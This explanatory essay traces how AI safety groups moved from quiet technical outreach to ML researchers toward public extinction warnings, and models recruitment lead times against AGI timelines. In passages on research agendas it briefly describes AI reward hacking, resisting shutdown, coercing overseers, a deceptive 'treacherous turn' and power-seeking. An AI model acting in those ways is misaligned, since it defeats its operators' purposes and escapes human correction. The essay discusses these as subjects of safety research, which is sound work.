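# Shortened AI timelines as a reason for replacing gradual outreach with explicit warnings

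## Gradual outreach to machine learning researchers before 2023

For years, many people who feared that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe relied on gradually persuading the researchers who were building it to take the risk seriously. They wrote papers, proposed research problems and helped students into safety careers, but mostly avoided discussing human extinction. From 2023, some safety organizations concluded that they probably had too little time left for this approach and began telling the public and governments explicitly that AI might kill everyone. Critics objected that the change gave up researchers' trust, which had been slow to build and which a premature alarm could waste.

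The dispute conflates two questions, whether time was running out and, if it was, whether explicit warnings were the right response. Some participants accept that time was short but still think the warnings were a mistake.

### Timelines and medians

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Forecasters differ on the exact definition, so two people who give different dates for AGI may not disagree. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI with a stated capability will arrive. Timelines are most useful as probabilities spread over years, but in conversation people usually give only the median, the date by which they think the AI is as likely as not to have arrived.

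A median AGI forecast doesn't show how likely a much earlier or later arrival is. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving within three years, 35 percent between years three and ten, 30 percent between years ten and thirty, and 20 percent later than that or never. Her median is ten years, but a plan that needs eight years to work would be too late if AGI arrived within three, and would have decades to spare if AGI still hadn't arrived after thirty. A colleague could have the same median but put only 2 percent on the first three years, which would give the two of them quite different reasons to hurry.

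### Why researchers were the audience

Gradual outreach was aimed at researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which engineers train a system on examples instead of writing out its rules. It meant building their interest in AI safety over years, through papers, research problems and careers, before emphasizing the largest risks.

Part of the appeal of outreach was the labor it could add to safety research. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, a forum essay on how to influence the field, starts from an estimate that other AI research outweighed safety research by 49 to 1. If that is roughly right, the total hours spent on safety would double if every researcher gave it another 2 percent of their time. The essay does not rely heavily on the figure, and it concedes that in a field without settled methods, doubling the hours would less than double the progress.

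Researchers also decide what counts as competent work. In the same essay, the author asks whether laboratories would use a reliable way to make AI safe if it added 10 percent to the computing needed to train a model. The author expected real solutions to be harder to adopt than that, because they would be messy and need adjusting for each new design, and researchers who didn't take the problem seriously would skip this work or do it badly. On this view, the profession's habits have to change before the solution exists. Winning over the leading researchers would help a lot, since the author expected their views to spread to everyone else.

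Credibility was another reason to win over researchers. A minister who hears from a philosopher that AI may be dangerous will eventually ask what the people who build it think, and may drop the matter if they seem unconcerned. Concern from inside the field is harder to dismiss. Safety advocates therefore had a reason to avoid saying anything that would make researchers stop taking them seriously, and many advocates thought talk of extinction would have that effect.

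### The 2016 agenda

Gradual outreach relied on technical framing, which presented safety as ordinary machine learning problems, such as robustness or monitoring, with little or no mention of extinction. The best-known early example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

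Sometimes a designer gives a robot the wrong objective. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Amodei and colleagues called this a negative side effect. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. This is reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal objective but defeats its purpose.

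In other cases the designer has the right objective but can't check it often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but no one has time to rule on every object it picks up. The remaining problems come from learning itself. A robot that experiments with mopping must not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and the harsh chemicals that worked on a factory floor may ruin an office (distributional shift, a difference between the conditions of training and use).

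Each problem came with experiments that a research group could begin immediately. For scalable oversight, one suggestion was to show a learning program its reward on a random tenth of its practice runs and see whether it could learn nearly as fast as a program that saw every reward.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) deliberately leaves out human extinction. Amodei and colleagues cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that did most to popularize the fear, but wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They thought that invoking them led to speculation and a loss of precision. Olah (2016), announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, similarly described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper has a short paragraph near the end, labeled "Futurist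 Community", on groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the hazards of very advanced AI. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and noted that these groups had done little on modern machine learning.

A careful reader can still find the larger worry in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its section on reward hacking notes that when a person gives out the reward, the system has an incentive "to coerce or harm them". Its section on side effects mentions that machines might stop a person from shutting them down, and calls this "an interesting problem in its own right". The acknowledgements disclose that a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, supported part of Paul Christiano's contribution. Amodei and colleagues left out the conclusion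 that some of their acquaintances drew from the same material.

### The 2021 agenda

Five years later Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, brought the list up to date. Two of the four, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. They grouped the open problems under four headings:

- Robustness is the ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attack. A self-driving car has to cope with a stop sign printed on a shirt; automated traders in the 2010 Flash Crash did not cope, and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.
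- Monitoring covers the detection of misuse, honest reporting of a model's confidence, and the search for hidden functions. An attacker might, for instance, train the face-recognition lock on a building to open for anyone who wears a certain piece of jewelry.
- Alignment means building systems whose goals represent human values and stay sound when a machine pursues them hard. A program in a boat-racing game had already shown the difficulty by scoring well while it drove the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats.
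- Systemic safety turns machine learning on the surroundings in which people use AI, through better cyberdefense and better forecasting for leaders in a crisis.

The paper's technical framing left room for urgency. To argue against delay, Hendrycks and colleagues cited a defense report that said about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They blamed competitive pressure for the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, and expected similar pressure on AI companies. They wanted safety to be an assumed part of the profession, as it is in engineering, where nobody has to ask for a "safe" bridge. But their examples came from aviation, finance and nuclear power, where other people survive a disaster and can investigate it.

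The paper says as little about extinction as its predecessors. The word "existential" appears only in the title of a work it cites. The closest it comes to the subject is in an appendix, which scores each problem for importance and gives the top score only to work that reduces the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes". People in the safety community would have known what a permanent catastrophe was, but a computer vision researcher could easily have overlooked the phrase or not read the appendix.

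Later work drew on both agendas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the 2016 definitions against real cases and describes the original taxonomy as "commonly cited". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the two papers to introduce AI safety and notes that the later one defines "safety" more broadly. This is decent evidence that technical framing could put problems on a field's agenda, but much weaker evidence that the field came to share the underlying fear, since a researcher can study reward hacking without believing that it might end civilization.

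### The admission of 2022

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside were publishing Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts for people who already worried about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin to humanity's prospects. They opened the fifth post by saying that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which Hendrycks had co-written in 2021, was for academics, and that much of that audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The post covers many of the same research areas, this time with existential risk as the stated motive.

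In 2021 the main argument for honest AI was that people who supervise a model need outputs that reflect what it has learned. In 2022 the argument was the risk of a "treacherous turn", in which a system deceives people about its plans and carries them out once nobody can correct it. Power-seeking got a passing mention in 2021 as one of several unintended goals that sometimes emerge, but it came first on the list in 2022, with a warning that misaligned power-seeking systems "could permanently disempower humanity". Even adversarial robustness, an established academic topic usually studied with doctored images, reappeared in 2022 as a requirement for safe superintelligence.

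The 2021 paper described real problems and openly declared an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". But Hendrycks had chosen his career to reduce existential risk, and he treated technical framing as a way to reach many researchers quickly. He and his co-authors fitted the argument to what the audience would accept. The 2016 paper reads similarly and is also silent on extreme scenarios, but it would be unfair to assume the same motive, because its stated objection to such scenarios was that they made discussion imprecise.

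The reluctance that Hendrycks and Woodside described grew out of AI's "winters", periods when big promises failed and the field lost funding and respect. Academics had learned that talk of human-level machines made them look unserious. *Reshaping the AI Industry* warns that talk of impending AGI and superintelligences taking over the world is "very much a faux pas" among specialists, and advises advocates to use precise terms suited to the listener instead. It also draws on public opinion research to argue that new claims do little to change the views of people who know a subject well, while a change of emphasis among things they already believe can have a large effect. Technical framing relies on this effect, because machine learning researchers already believe that models fail in unfamiliar conditions and the advocate only has to make those failures seem more important.

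### Impatience before ChatGPT

By then some people had lost patience with the slow pace. In June 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, published a post called *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*. He listed reasons why researchers avoided the subject, including the attitude that "that's not my job". In the Twitter thread behind the post, Kerry Vaughan said he had assumed that people at OpenAI discussed existential risk widely, because worry about it seemed to have been part of the reason for founding the company. He asked whether he was wrong. Michael Page joked about all the caveats he ought to add, then replied that, in short, people there did not discuss it widely.

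One offhand reply is weak evidence about a whole company, and Bensinger's post shows impatience more clearly than it shows the cause. A person may find the conversation too slow because he expects AGI soon, or because he thinks years of tact have achieved too little, which he could think even if AGI were forty years away. But the post appeared five months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and MIRI turned to public warnings later still, so the shock of ChatGPT cannot fully explain the loss of patience.

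Appeals to the public were also already under discussion, but without much enthusiasm. *Reshaping the AI Industry* compared them to putting out a fire with a flamethrower. It warned that campaigners might get clumsy laws full of loopholes or become targets of the public's anger themselves, and that any success would make researchers less willing to listen. But it called turning to outsiders "an obvious Plan B" if cooperation with researchers failed.

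## What organizations said when they turned to explicit warnings

Most of the safety organizations that began to issue or support explicit warnings in 2023, often with a call to slow or stop AI development, published their reasons, which usually included fast AI progress. But MIRI, which changed course most sharply, wrote that it had already expected AGI soon. The careers organization 80,000 Hours relied most on its forecast, but it responded by putting more effort into recruitment.

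### The fire alarm of April 2022

A forum member had made the argument from short timelines in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, appealed to the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. After a week of new papers, including Google's announcement of its PaLM language model, the author estimated a more than 30 percent chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" in three to seven years.

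The author wrote that nobody knew how to build a system that would pursue a goal and still let people switch it off, and that most AI researchers had never considered the problem because they did not believe in AGI. The author called getting every AI expert to think it through "the single most important thing we can do" and proposed mass advocacy among experts, with the aim of restricting the computing power that anyone could use for such systems. Gradual outreach had courted the same experts for years, but the author wanted to start within weeks. The author also denied that a false alarm would do any harm, arguing that even if the machines had not begun to improve themselves three years later, their effects on society would be large enough to justify the warning.

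Readers objected that the post contained no plan. One, who spent time around EA's leaders, feared that if the movement sounded an alarm, it would use up its influence and "nothing real would happen". The same reader offered to argue for any strategy that someone could show would work. Another expected governments to respond to a successful alarm with hasty measures, such as badly aimed bans, and to move power from researchers to agencies that safety advocates could not influence. Someone else wondered whether the papers had come out together because of a conference deadline, in which case one alarming week would be poor evidence of a trend.

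On April 10, within days of publishing the post, the author retracted the call and described it as "rash and ill-conceived". The author stood by the probability of roughly human-level AI, but no longer believed that an alarm would produce the careful, coordinated effort the situation needed, and had also come to doubt that AI built in this way would improve itself very quickly. A belief that only three to seven years remain may be a good reason to abandon a slow plan, but it doesn't show what should replace it.

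### Two public statements in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023, called mainly for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It does not use the word "extinction". It comes closest to raising the possibility in questions such as whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which appear alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs.

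The institute justified its demand for a pause by pointing to the speed of events. It said that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", that their systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that nobody was planning for the consequences with nearly enough care. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now." It wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety protocols, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop on their own. The letter contains no estimate of when AGI would arrive.

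Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute did state an assumption about timelines, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Answering the charge that it was feeding hype, it wrote that it assumed AGI was possible "and sooner than many expected", though it admitted it might be wrong. For readers who still thought AGI was hype, it gave reasons for concern that did not depend on AGI, including an experiment in which researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons. So the institute held a short-timelines view but tried to make a case for the pause that people without that view could accept.

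Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a physicist at MIT, emphasized timelines more when he spoke for himself. According to *The case for halting AI development*, a forum summary of a podcast he recorded a few hours before the letter came out, he expected AGI much sooner than most safety researchers did. He did not see safety research keeping pace with AI development, and he thought a coordinated global pause was the only chance to make the necessary changes.

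Tegmark again began with the speed of progress when Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, asked him six months later what he had been trying to accomplish. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that AI with a human command of language and common knowledge was decades away, and then GPT-4 arrived. But his "key goal" was to make it safe for people to talk about their anxiety about AI, because many kept quiet for fear that others would call them "Luddite scaremongers". He had never expected an immediate pause. The speed of progress explains why Tegmark acted in 2023. He chose a public letter with famous names on it because people were keeping quiet, which would have been a reason for such a letter even if AGI were decades away.

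The institute kept comparing the pace of AI with the pace of lawmaking. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) reviewed the year after the letter and listed an American executive order, an international summit in Britain and the European Union's AI Act. He concluded that regulation had progressed, "but the technology has advanced faster". In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Those conditions don't depend on an AGI date either, so a government could accept them whether it expected superintelligence in three years or in thirty.

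The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known explicit warning on May 30, 2023. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places the danger beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was the lead author of the 2016 paper that had left extinction out.

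The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had once thought many academics unready for this subject but was now asking them to sign a statement that used the word "extinction". In the press release he said, "It's not too early to put guardrails in place", rather than that time had run out. People usually say "not too early" to an audience that thinks the danger is remote. He recalled that the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and he also drew a comparison with the conversations nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb was built. Both comparisons support preparing for a disaster in advance, regardless of how soon it will come.

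*Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, a report by the German broadcaster DW, includes part of the preamble that the center placed above the statement. The center wrote that people found it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts and public figures shared the worry. Tegmark gave a similar account of the pause letter. Researchers might each worry in private and assume that colleagues would think them foolish, and a list of names would correct that assumption. The statement contained no forecast, which also made it easier to sign for people who disagreed about when AGI would arrive, although the center did not mention this as a reason.

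The Center for AI Safety did discuss timelines a week later, in a separate item in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*. It cited OpenAI's remark that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, compared the size of AI models with that of the human brain, and described how AI was beginning to speed up AI research. It did not connect any of this to the decision to publish the statement. Neither the press release nor the newsletter explains why Hendrycks now thought researchers would tolerate the subject. The center had not given up on researchers, since it still described its methods as research, advocacy and "field-building", the usual name for recruiting and training people to work on a problem.

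### MIRI's three reasons

MIRI gave the fullest explanation in its *Mission and Strategy Update*, which its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in January 2024 (MIRI, 2024). The organization had changed direction before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It reversed course in about 2003, after one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that the assumption was wrong, and then went through periods of community-building and technical research. In 2023 its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Public communication would serve that aim, and research would probably have a lower priority than either.

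Until then, Bourgon wrote, MIRI had mostly done alignment research and "outreach to technical audiences", meaning people who might do relevant technical work. This outreach had little in common with the technical framing of the 2016 and 2021 research agendas. In 2022 Yudkowsky titled an essay for these readers *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. MIRI had been frank about extinction for years, so the main change in 2023 was its audience.

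Bourgon attributed the new outreach to three developments, one of them technical. He said GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, were "more impressive than some of us expected". "We already had short timelines," he wrote, but the models made some staff think that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. In a footnote, he explained that AGI might be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to be thirty or more years away, and he reported a median estimate of nine years from a poll of most MIRI researchers.

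The public and policymakers had also been more open to arguments about extinction than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023 and wrote an article for *TIME* in March, in which he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. The article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Bourgon wrote that the reception of both had pleasantly surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote in the article that he had already noticed many non-specialists reacting sensibly when they first heard about the risk. But the Center for AI Safety recalled in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before.

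The remaining development was a shift in the Overton window, the range of views people can state publicly without being dismissed as extreme. Bourgon cited as evidence public statements by the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. One organization's warning thus became part of another's reason for warning. He had also attended a US Senate forum where majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe caused by AI.

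A belief that MIRI already held can't by itself explain why it changed strategy in 2023 and not in 2021. GPT-4 may have been the deciding factor for some of the staff, and Bourgon wrote that it had made them more pessimistic. But pessimism alone isn't a reason to talk to senators rather than engineers. MIRI also needed some reason to think that senators would listen, and the other two developments provided one.

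### Technical work that would not finish in time

Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had hoped much more for a technical solution than for an international halt, because the obstacles to a halt were so obvious. It changed its mind because its hope "in anyone finding technical solutions in time" had fallen, while the moderate success of its communications had raised its hopes of persuading people. The words "in time" show that timelines were again part of MIRI's reasoning. Bourgon still thought the political route was very unlikely to work, but he thought every other plan he knew of was less likely to.

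Whether a solution comes in time depends on how soon AGI arrives and how long it takes to make AGI safe. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and a solution in five has no need to stop AI development, but someone who expects AGI in forty years and a solution in a hundred needs a halt about as much as MIRI does, with more time to arrange it. MIRI emphasized the difficulty of the problem. Bourgon said the "primary reason" for its pessimism was that people's technical understanding seemed vastly lower than the task was likely to require. He also complained that most of the field was working on topics that missed the core difficulties. Recruiting researchers faster would not have addressed this complaint unless the recruits worked on different topics.

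MIRI lost faith in its main research program about two years before ChatGPT. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In its year-end update for 2024, MIRI said it had begun to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and had turned to communications and governance in 2023. It concluded that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", by which it meant technical progress, not outreach. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for another plan and settled on public warnings when they began to look promising.

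In a brief summary in MIRI's April 2024 newsletter, Harlan Stewart wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about governments agreeing to hold back the most advanced AI for a very long time. He didn't mention recruitment either.

Some readers of Bourgon's update disputed his estimate of how hard alignment would be. One thought that a solution was possible within ten years, or much sooner. This reader argued that past failures were weak evidence, because perhaps ten to twenty people had tried original approaches and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein published special relativity, and a field can look stuck until someone drops a bad concept. Another commenter, apparently a member of MIRI's staff, replied that they would have been "much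 less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

### Blunt speech to a wider audience

In May 2024 MIRI (2024) published a *Communications Strategy*, written by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, "before it is too late". Duleba wrote that "the clock is ticking", because laboratories continued to train more powerful systems with no sweeping legislation in sight. She therefore made a more modest request, that governments and laboratories prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

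Her reasons for speaking bluntly were separate from the shortage of time. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and avoid losing credibility by sounding strange. She replied that plenty of organizations already did this, and that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a watered-down message. She thought audiences were tired of ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them. She thought the most important reason was probably the size of MIRI's request. In her view, policymakers would shut down an industry only if they really understood that it might kill everyone, including their own children, and a softened message would not make them understand that.

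All of this could be true even if AGI were thirty years away. Duleba's claims were about how audiences respond and how much MIRI was asking for, and she offered little evidence for them beyond her own judgment. She gave no names or numbers to support the claim of private agreement. She conceded that MIRI was fairly new to communications and policy, was very likely making some mistakes, and might lose invitations in the short term by speaking bluntly.

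Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the public, whose opinions matter to elected officials. She did not expect to convince a large majority of AI experts and did not think MIRI had to. But she did not want to abandon very technical people, whom she considered MIRI's strongest advocates and the only audience able to hold its arguments to a high standard. Bourgon had included AI researchers among the groups that might influence policymakers. MIRI had once approached researchers as the people who might solve the problem, and it now also wanted them to help persuade governments. Lisa Thiergart, who managed research at MIRI, dissented from the new priorities in a footnote to Bourgon's update.

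The new approach was not especially quick. Duleba planned to begin with a website, a short book and an online reference, which she expected to remain useful for years, but she was short of people to write them. When a reader commented on MIRI's 2024 year-end update that it contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, a member of MIRI's communications team replied that much of the year's energy had gone into "revving up". By then more than a year and a half had passed since the *TIME* article. Public warnings also have a lead time before they produce useful results, and MIRI did not claim in these documents that it was shorter than the lead time for recruiting researchers.

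### More recruitment at 80,000 Hours

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, announced that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It put timelines at the top of its reasons. It wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago", and cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, a study of the limits on AI's growth by the research group Epoch, and the opinions of insiders at AI companies. It also thought there was an opportunity to influence AGI before governments and others had settled the laws and norms, and that it was well placed to help more people use that opportunity.

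80,000 Hours responded to short timelines mainly by shifting its focus to AI and planning more recruitment. It had ranked AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, but it now planned to produce few or no articles on careers unrelated to AI and do less to build the wider EA community. It intended to communicate more about the risks of advanced AI, do more headhunting and outreach to promising candidates, and give more attention to its job listings. It suggested that other people consider whether to "shorten your impact-payoff horizons", which means preferring work that produces results sooner.

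In *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, an organizer of student groups similarly advised such groups to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two or three years. This was a personal opinion, not any organization's policy, but it shows that a person can accept very short timelines and respond by changing whom to recruit.

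80,000 Hours later pushed back its AGI forecast but kept its strategy. The current version of its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* says AGI could plausibly arrive "within the next decade". A note says that through January 2026 the page referred to AGI by 2030. The organization still considers 2030 plausible but now gives more probability to the years from 2030 to 2035, and it gives neither period more than half. It may have kept its strategy because a decade still seemed short for a problem of this size.

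A critic in the forum discussion accepted that timelines had shortened but asked whether the case for AGI being an existential risk had become any stronger. The critic wrote that there had been both progress and setbacks, and some evidence that AI would arrive sooner but improve more gradually afterward. A recent recruit to 80,000 Hours replied that the change might rest on a misjudgment of the size of the risk, or might harm the wider community, but welcomed an organization that acted on what its staff believed.

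### The stated reasons compared

None of these organizations made the full argument that neutral recruitment of researchers had become too slow and that explicit warnings therefore had to replace it. To do so, an organization would have to compare how long recruitment takes with the time left before AGI, and give a reason to expect warnings to work faster. MIRI argued that technical research was too slow, and the Future of Life Institute said the same of lawmaking. The Center for AI Safety did not cite timelines as a reason for its statement, and 80,000 Hours wanted more recruits.

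Social Change Lab, an outside group that studies protest movements, came closer to the complaint about outreach. Its report, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, described most AI advocacy as "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". But the quoted line is about advocacy in general, and it gives no AGI date by which to judge how slow is too slow. Some staff at the four organizations may well have privately concluded from short timelines that neutral recruitment was failing, but the organizations publicly gave the following reasons.

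| Organization | Date | Earlier approach | Stated reasons | Weight given to timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Research grants, principles and policy work | Race between laboratories; AI competitive with people at general tasks; weak oversight; people afraid to speak | Considerable. Fast progress is central, but the letter has no AGI date |
| Center for AI Safety | May 2023 | Research and field-building | Severe risks hard to discuss; wish to show how many experts were worried; need to prepare early | None stated |
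| MIRI | 2023, explained in 2024 | Alignment research and outreach to technical audiences | Impressive new models; receptive public and policymakers; wider Overton window; less hope of a technical solution in time | Moderate. It already had short timelines and stressed the difficulty of alignment |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | Career advice on many problems, with AI ranked first | AGI plausible by 2030, later "within the next decade"; laws and norms still open; well placed to help | Heavy, as a reason to focus on AI and recruit more people for it |

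## The argument that recruitment takes longer than the time left

Recruitment has a long lead time, and if AGI might arrive before the recruits produce anything useful, advocates have an obvious reason to look for something faster. No organization that turned to explicit warnings published this argument in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Recruiting researchers produces useful results only after a long delay.
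2. Dangerous AI may arrive before that delay is over.
3. Explicit warnings can produce useful results sooner.
4. Therefore safety advocates should move effort from recruitment to warnings.

People who expected AGI much later had used similar reasoning to support recruitment. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in more recruits. He thought research on a specific danger was better left until later, because people working decades ahead could easily choose the wrong problem. He guessed that research done that early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have closer to the time.

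In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on growth and on choosing a direction. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, enough for several rounds of recruits to train and then recruit others. Someone who expects AGI within five years can accept everything Ord said about growth and still conclude that it is too late to benefit from it.

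### A nineteen-year program

In 2022 Chris Leong, who works on building the AI safety community, estimated how long a local recruitment program would take. He allowed two years to develop it, two to scale it up, five to run it, five for members to become capable researchers and five for the research itself. The total is nineteen years, so a program that began in 2022 would finish in 2041.

But only the last benefits take nineteen years to arrive. Someone who joins as soon as the program exists, at the end of year two, could be doing useful research by year seven. Someone who joins at the end of year nine, as recruitment closes, becomes a capable researcher in year fourteen and completes five years of research in year nineteen. The program would therefore lose only its last few projects if AGI arrived in year eighteen, but nearly all its research if AGI arrived in year six.

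The four years of development and scaling also apply only to a new program. By 2025 several programs were already established, including ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that admission was nearly as competitive as Harvard's. An organizer who can send people to MATS doesn't have to wait for a new program to grow. With that many applicants, though, more mentors would probably add researchers faster than more persuasion would.

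### The chance of finishing in time

As an illustration and not a forecast, the author assumes that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each year. If the median is *m* years away, the chance that AGI is still absent after *t* years is 0.5 to the power *t*/*m*. With a median of nine years, the figure MIRI reported from its staff poll, the chance after seven years is 0.5 to the power 7/9, or about 58 percent.

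| Median time to AGI | Chance of arrival each year | Still absent after 7 years | Still absent after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 16% | 30% | 4% |
| 9 years | 7% | 58% | 23% |
| 30 years | 2% | 85% | 64% |

Suppose the program's benefits are spread evenly between years seven and nineteen and stop when AGI arrives. On average, the program keeps about 74 percent of its value if the median estimate for AGI's arrival is thirty years away, 38 percent if it is nine and 13 percent if it is four. A person whose median falls from thirty years to nine should value the program about half as much as before, but she should change her plans only if an alternative is more than half as valuable as the program used to seem. If her median falls to four years, the program is worth about a sixth of what it was, and many more alternatives will be better.

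Ord did a similar calculation in *Broad Timelines* (2026), twelve years after his essay on timing. He recalled that he used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book. He estimated that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, counting planning, writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to find it. But he gave transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned, only a one in five chance of arriving within those five years, so the book kept 80 percent of its expected value. Ord guessed that if a person's best option took five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

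Forecasters usually draw a curve that peaks a few years away and has a long tail, rather than assuming a constant yearly chance. Ord describes the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and is known for expecting AGI soon. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, but he gave a 10 percent chance that AI would take more than 25 years to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A constant yearly chance with the same median leaves only about 1 percent for that. So even on Kokotajlo's forecast, a nineteen-year program has at least a 10 percent chance of finishing in time, rather than 4 percent.

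The calculation also assumes that unfinished work is worth nothing once AGI arrives. The forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes this for research, arguing that people could hand a half-finished agenda to AI systems that can continue it, and that without such agendas they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. Handing over an agenda helps only if people can trust those systems with safety research and have time to use the results. It also helps a researcher who has begun an agenda more than a student still learning the basics.

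And the calculation takes the arrival date as fixed, although the purpose of many warnings is to postpone it.

### Quicker ways to recruit

Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks's co-author on Pragmatic AI Safety, replied to Leong that undergraduate recruitment and talks with established researchers work on different timescales. An undergraduate has to finish a degree and learn to do research, while a machine learning professor already knows how and may also have students and computers. If a conversation changes her mind, she could start on a safety problem within months, without most of the five years Leong allowed for training. But she may be harder to convince, and it may take years of papers on respectable problems before she agrees to the conversation.

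Woodside's reply matters because much gradual outreach was aimed at people like her. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed experiments that a working research group could begin immediately. A nineteen-year estimate for a student program is weak evidence of how long that kind of outreach takes.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought judged outreach to high school and college students much less valuable if the date is 2027 than if it is 2035 or 2045. It judged the same of supporting a politician who is running for a junior office, since she needs time to reach a more influential one. Both examples support the claim that short timelines make slow recruitment less valuable,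 including in politics.

Some people who do this work think the delay is shorter even for students. In the discussion of *the case for ai safety capacity building work*, one participant wrote that, except for high school students, people often began doing useful work within a year of first getting engaged, and that these included some university students. If so, most recruitment and training still looks very good on very short timelines. But this is one person's impression, and an organizer is likely to remember students who quickly became useful better than those who drifted away. Experienced recruits become useful quickly partly because they have already spent years getting good at something else, and another participant asked what society loses when people with long experience in public health or other worthy causes feel pressure to work on AI.

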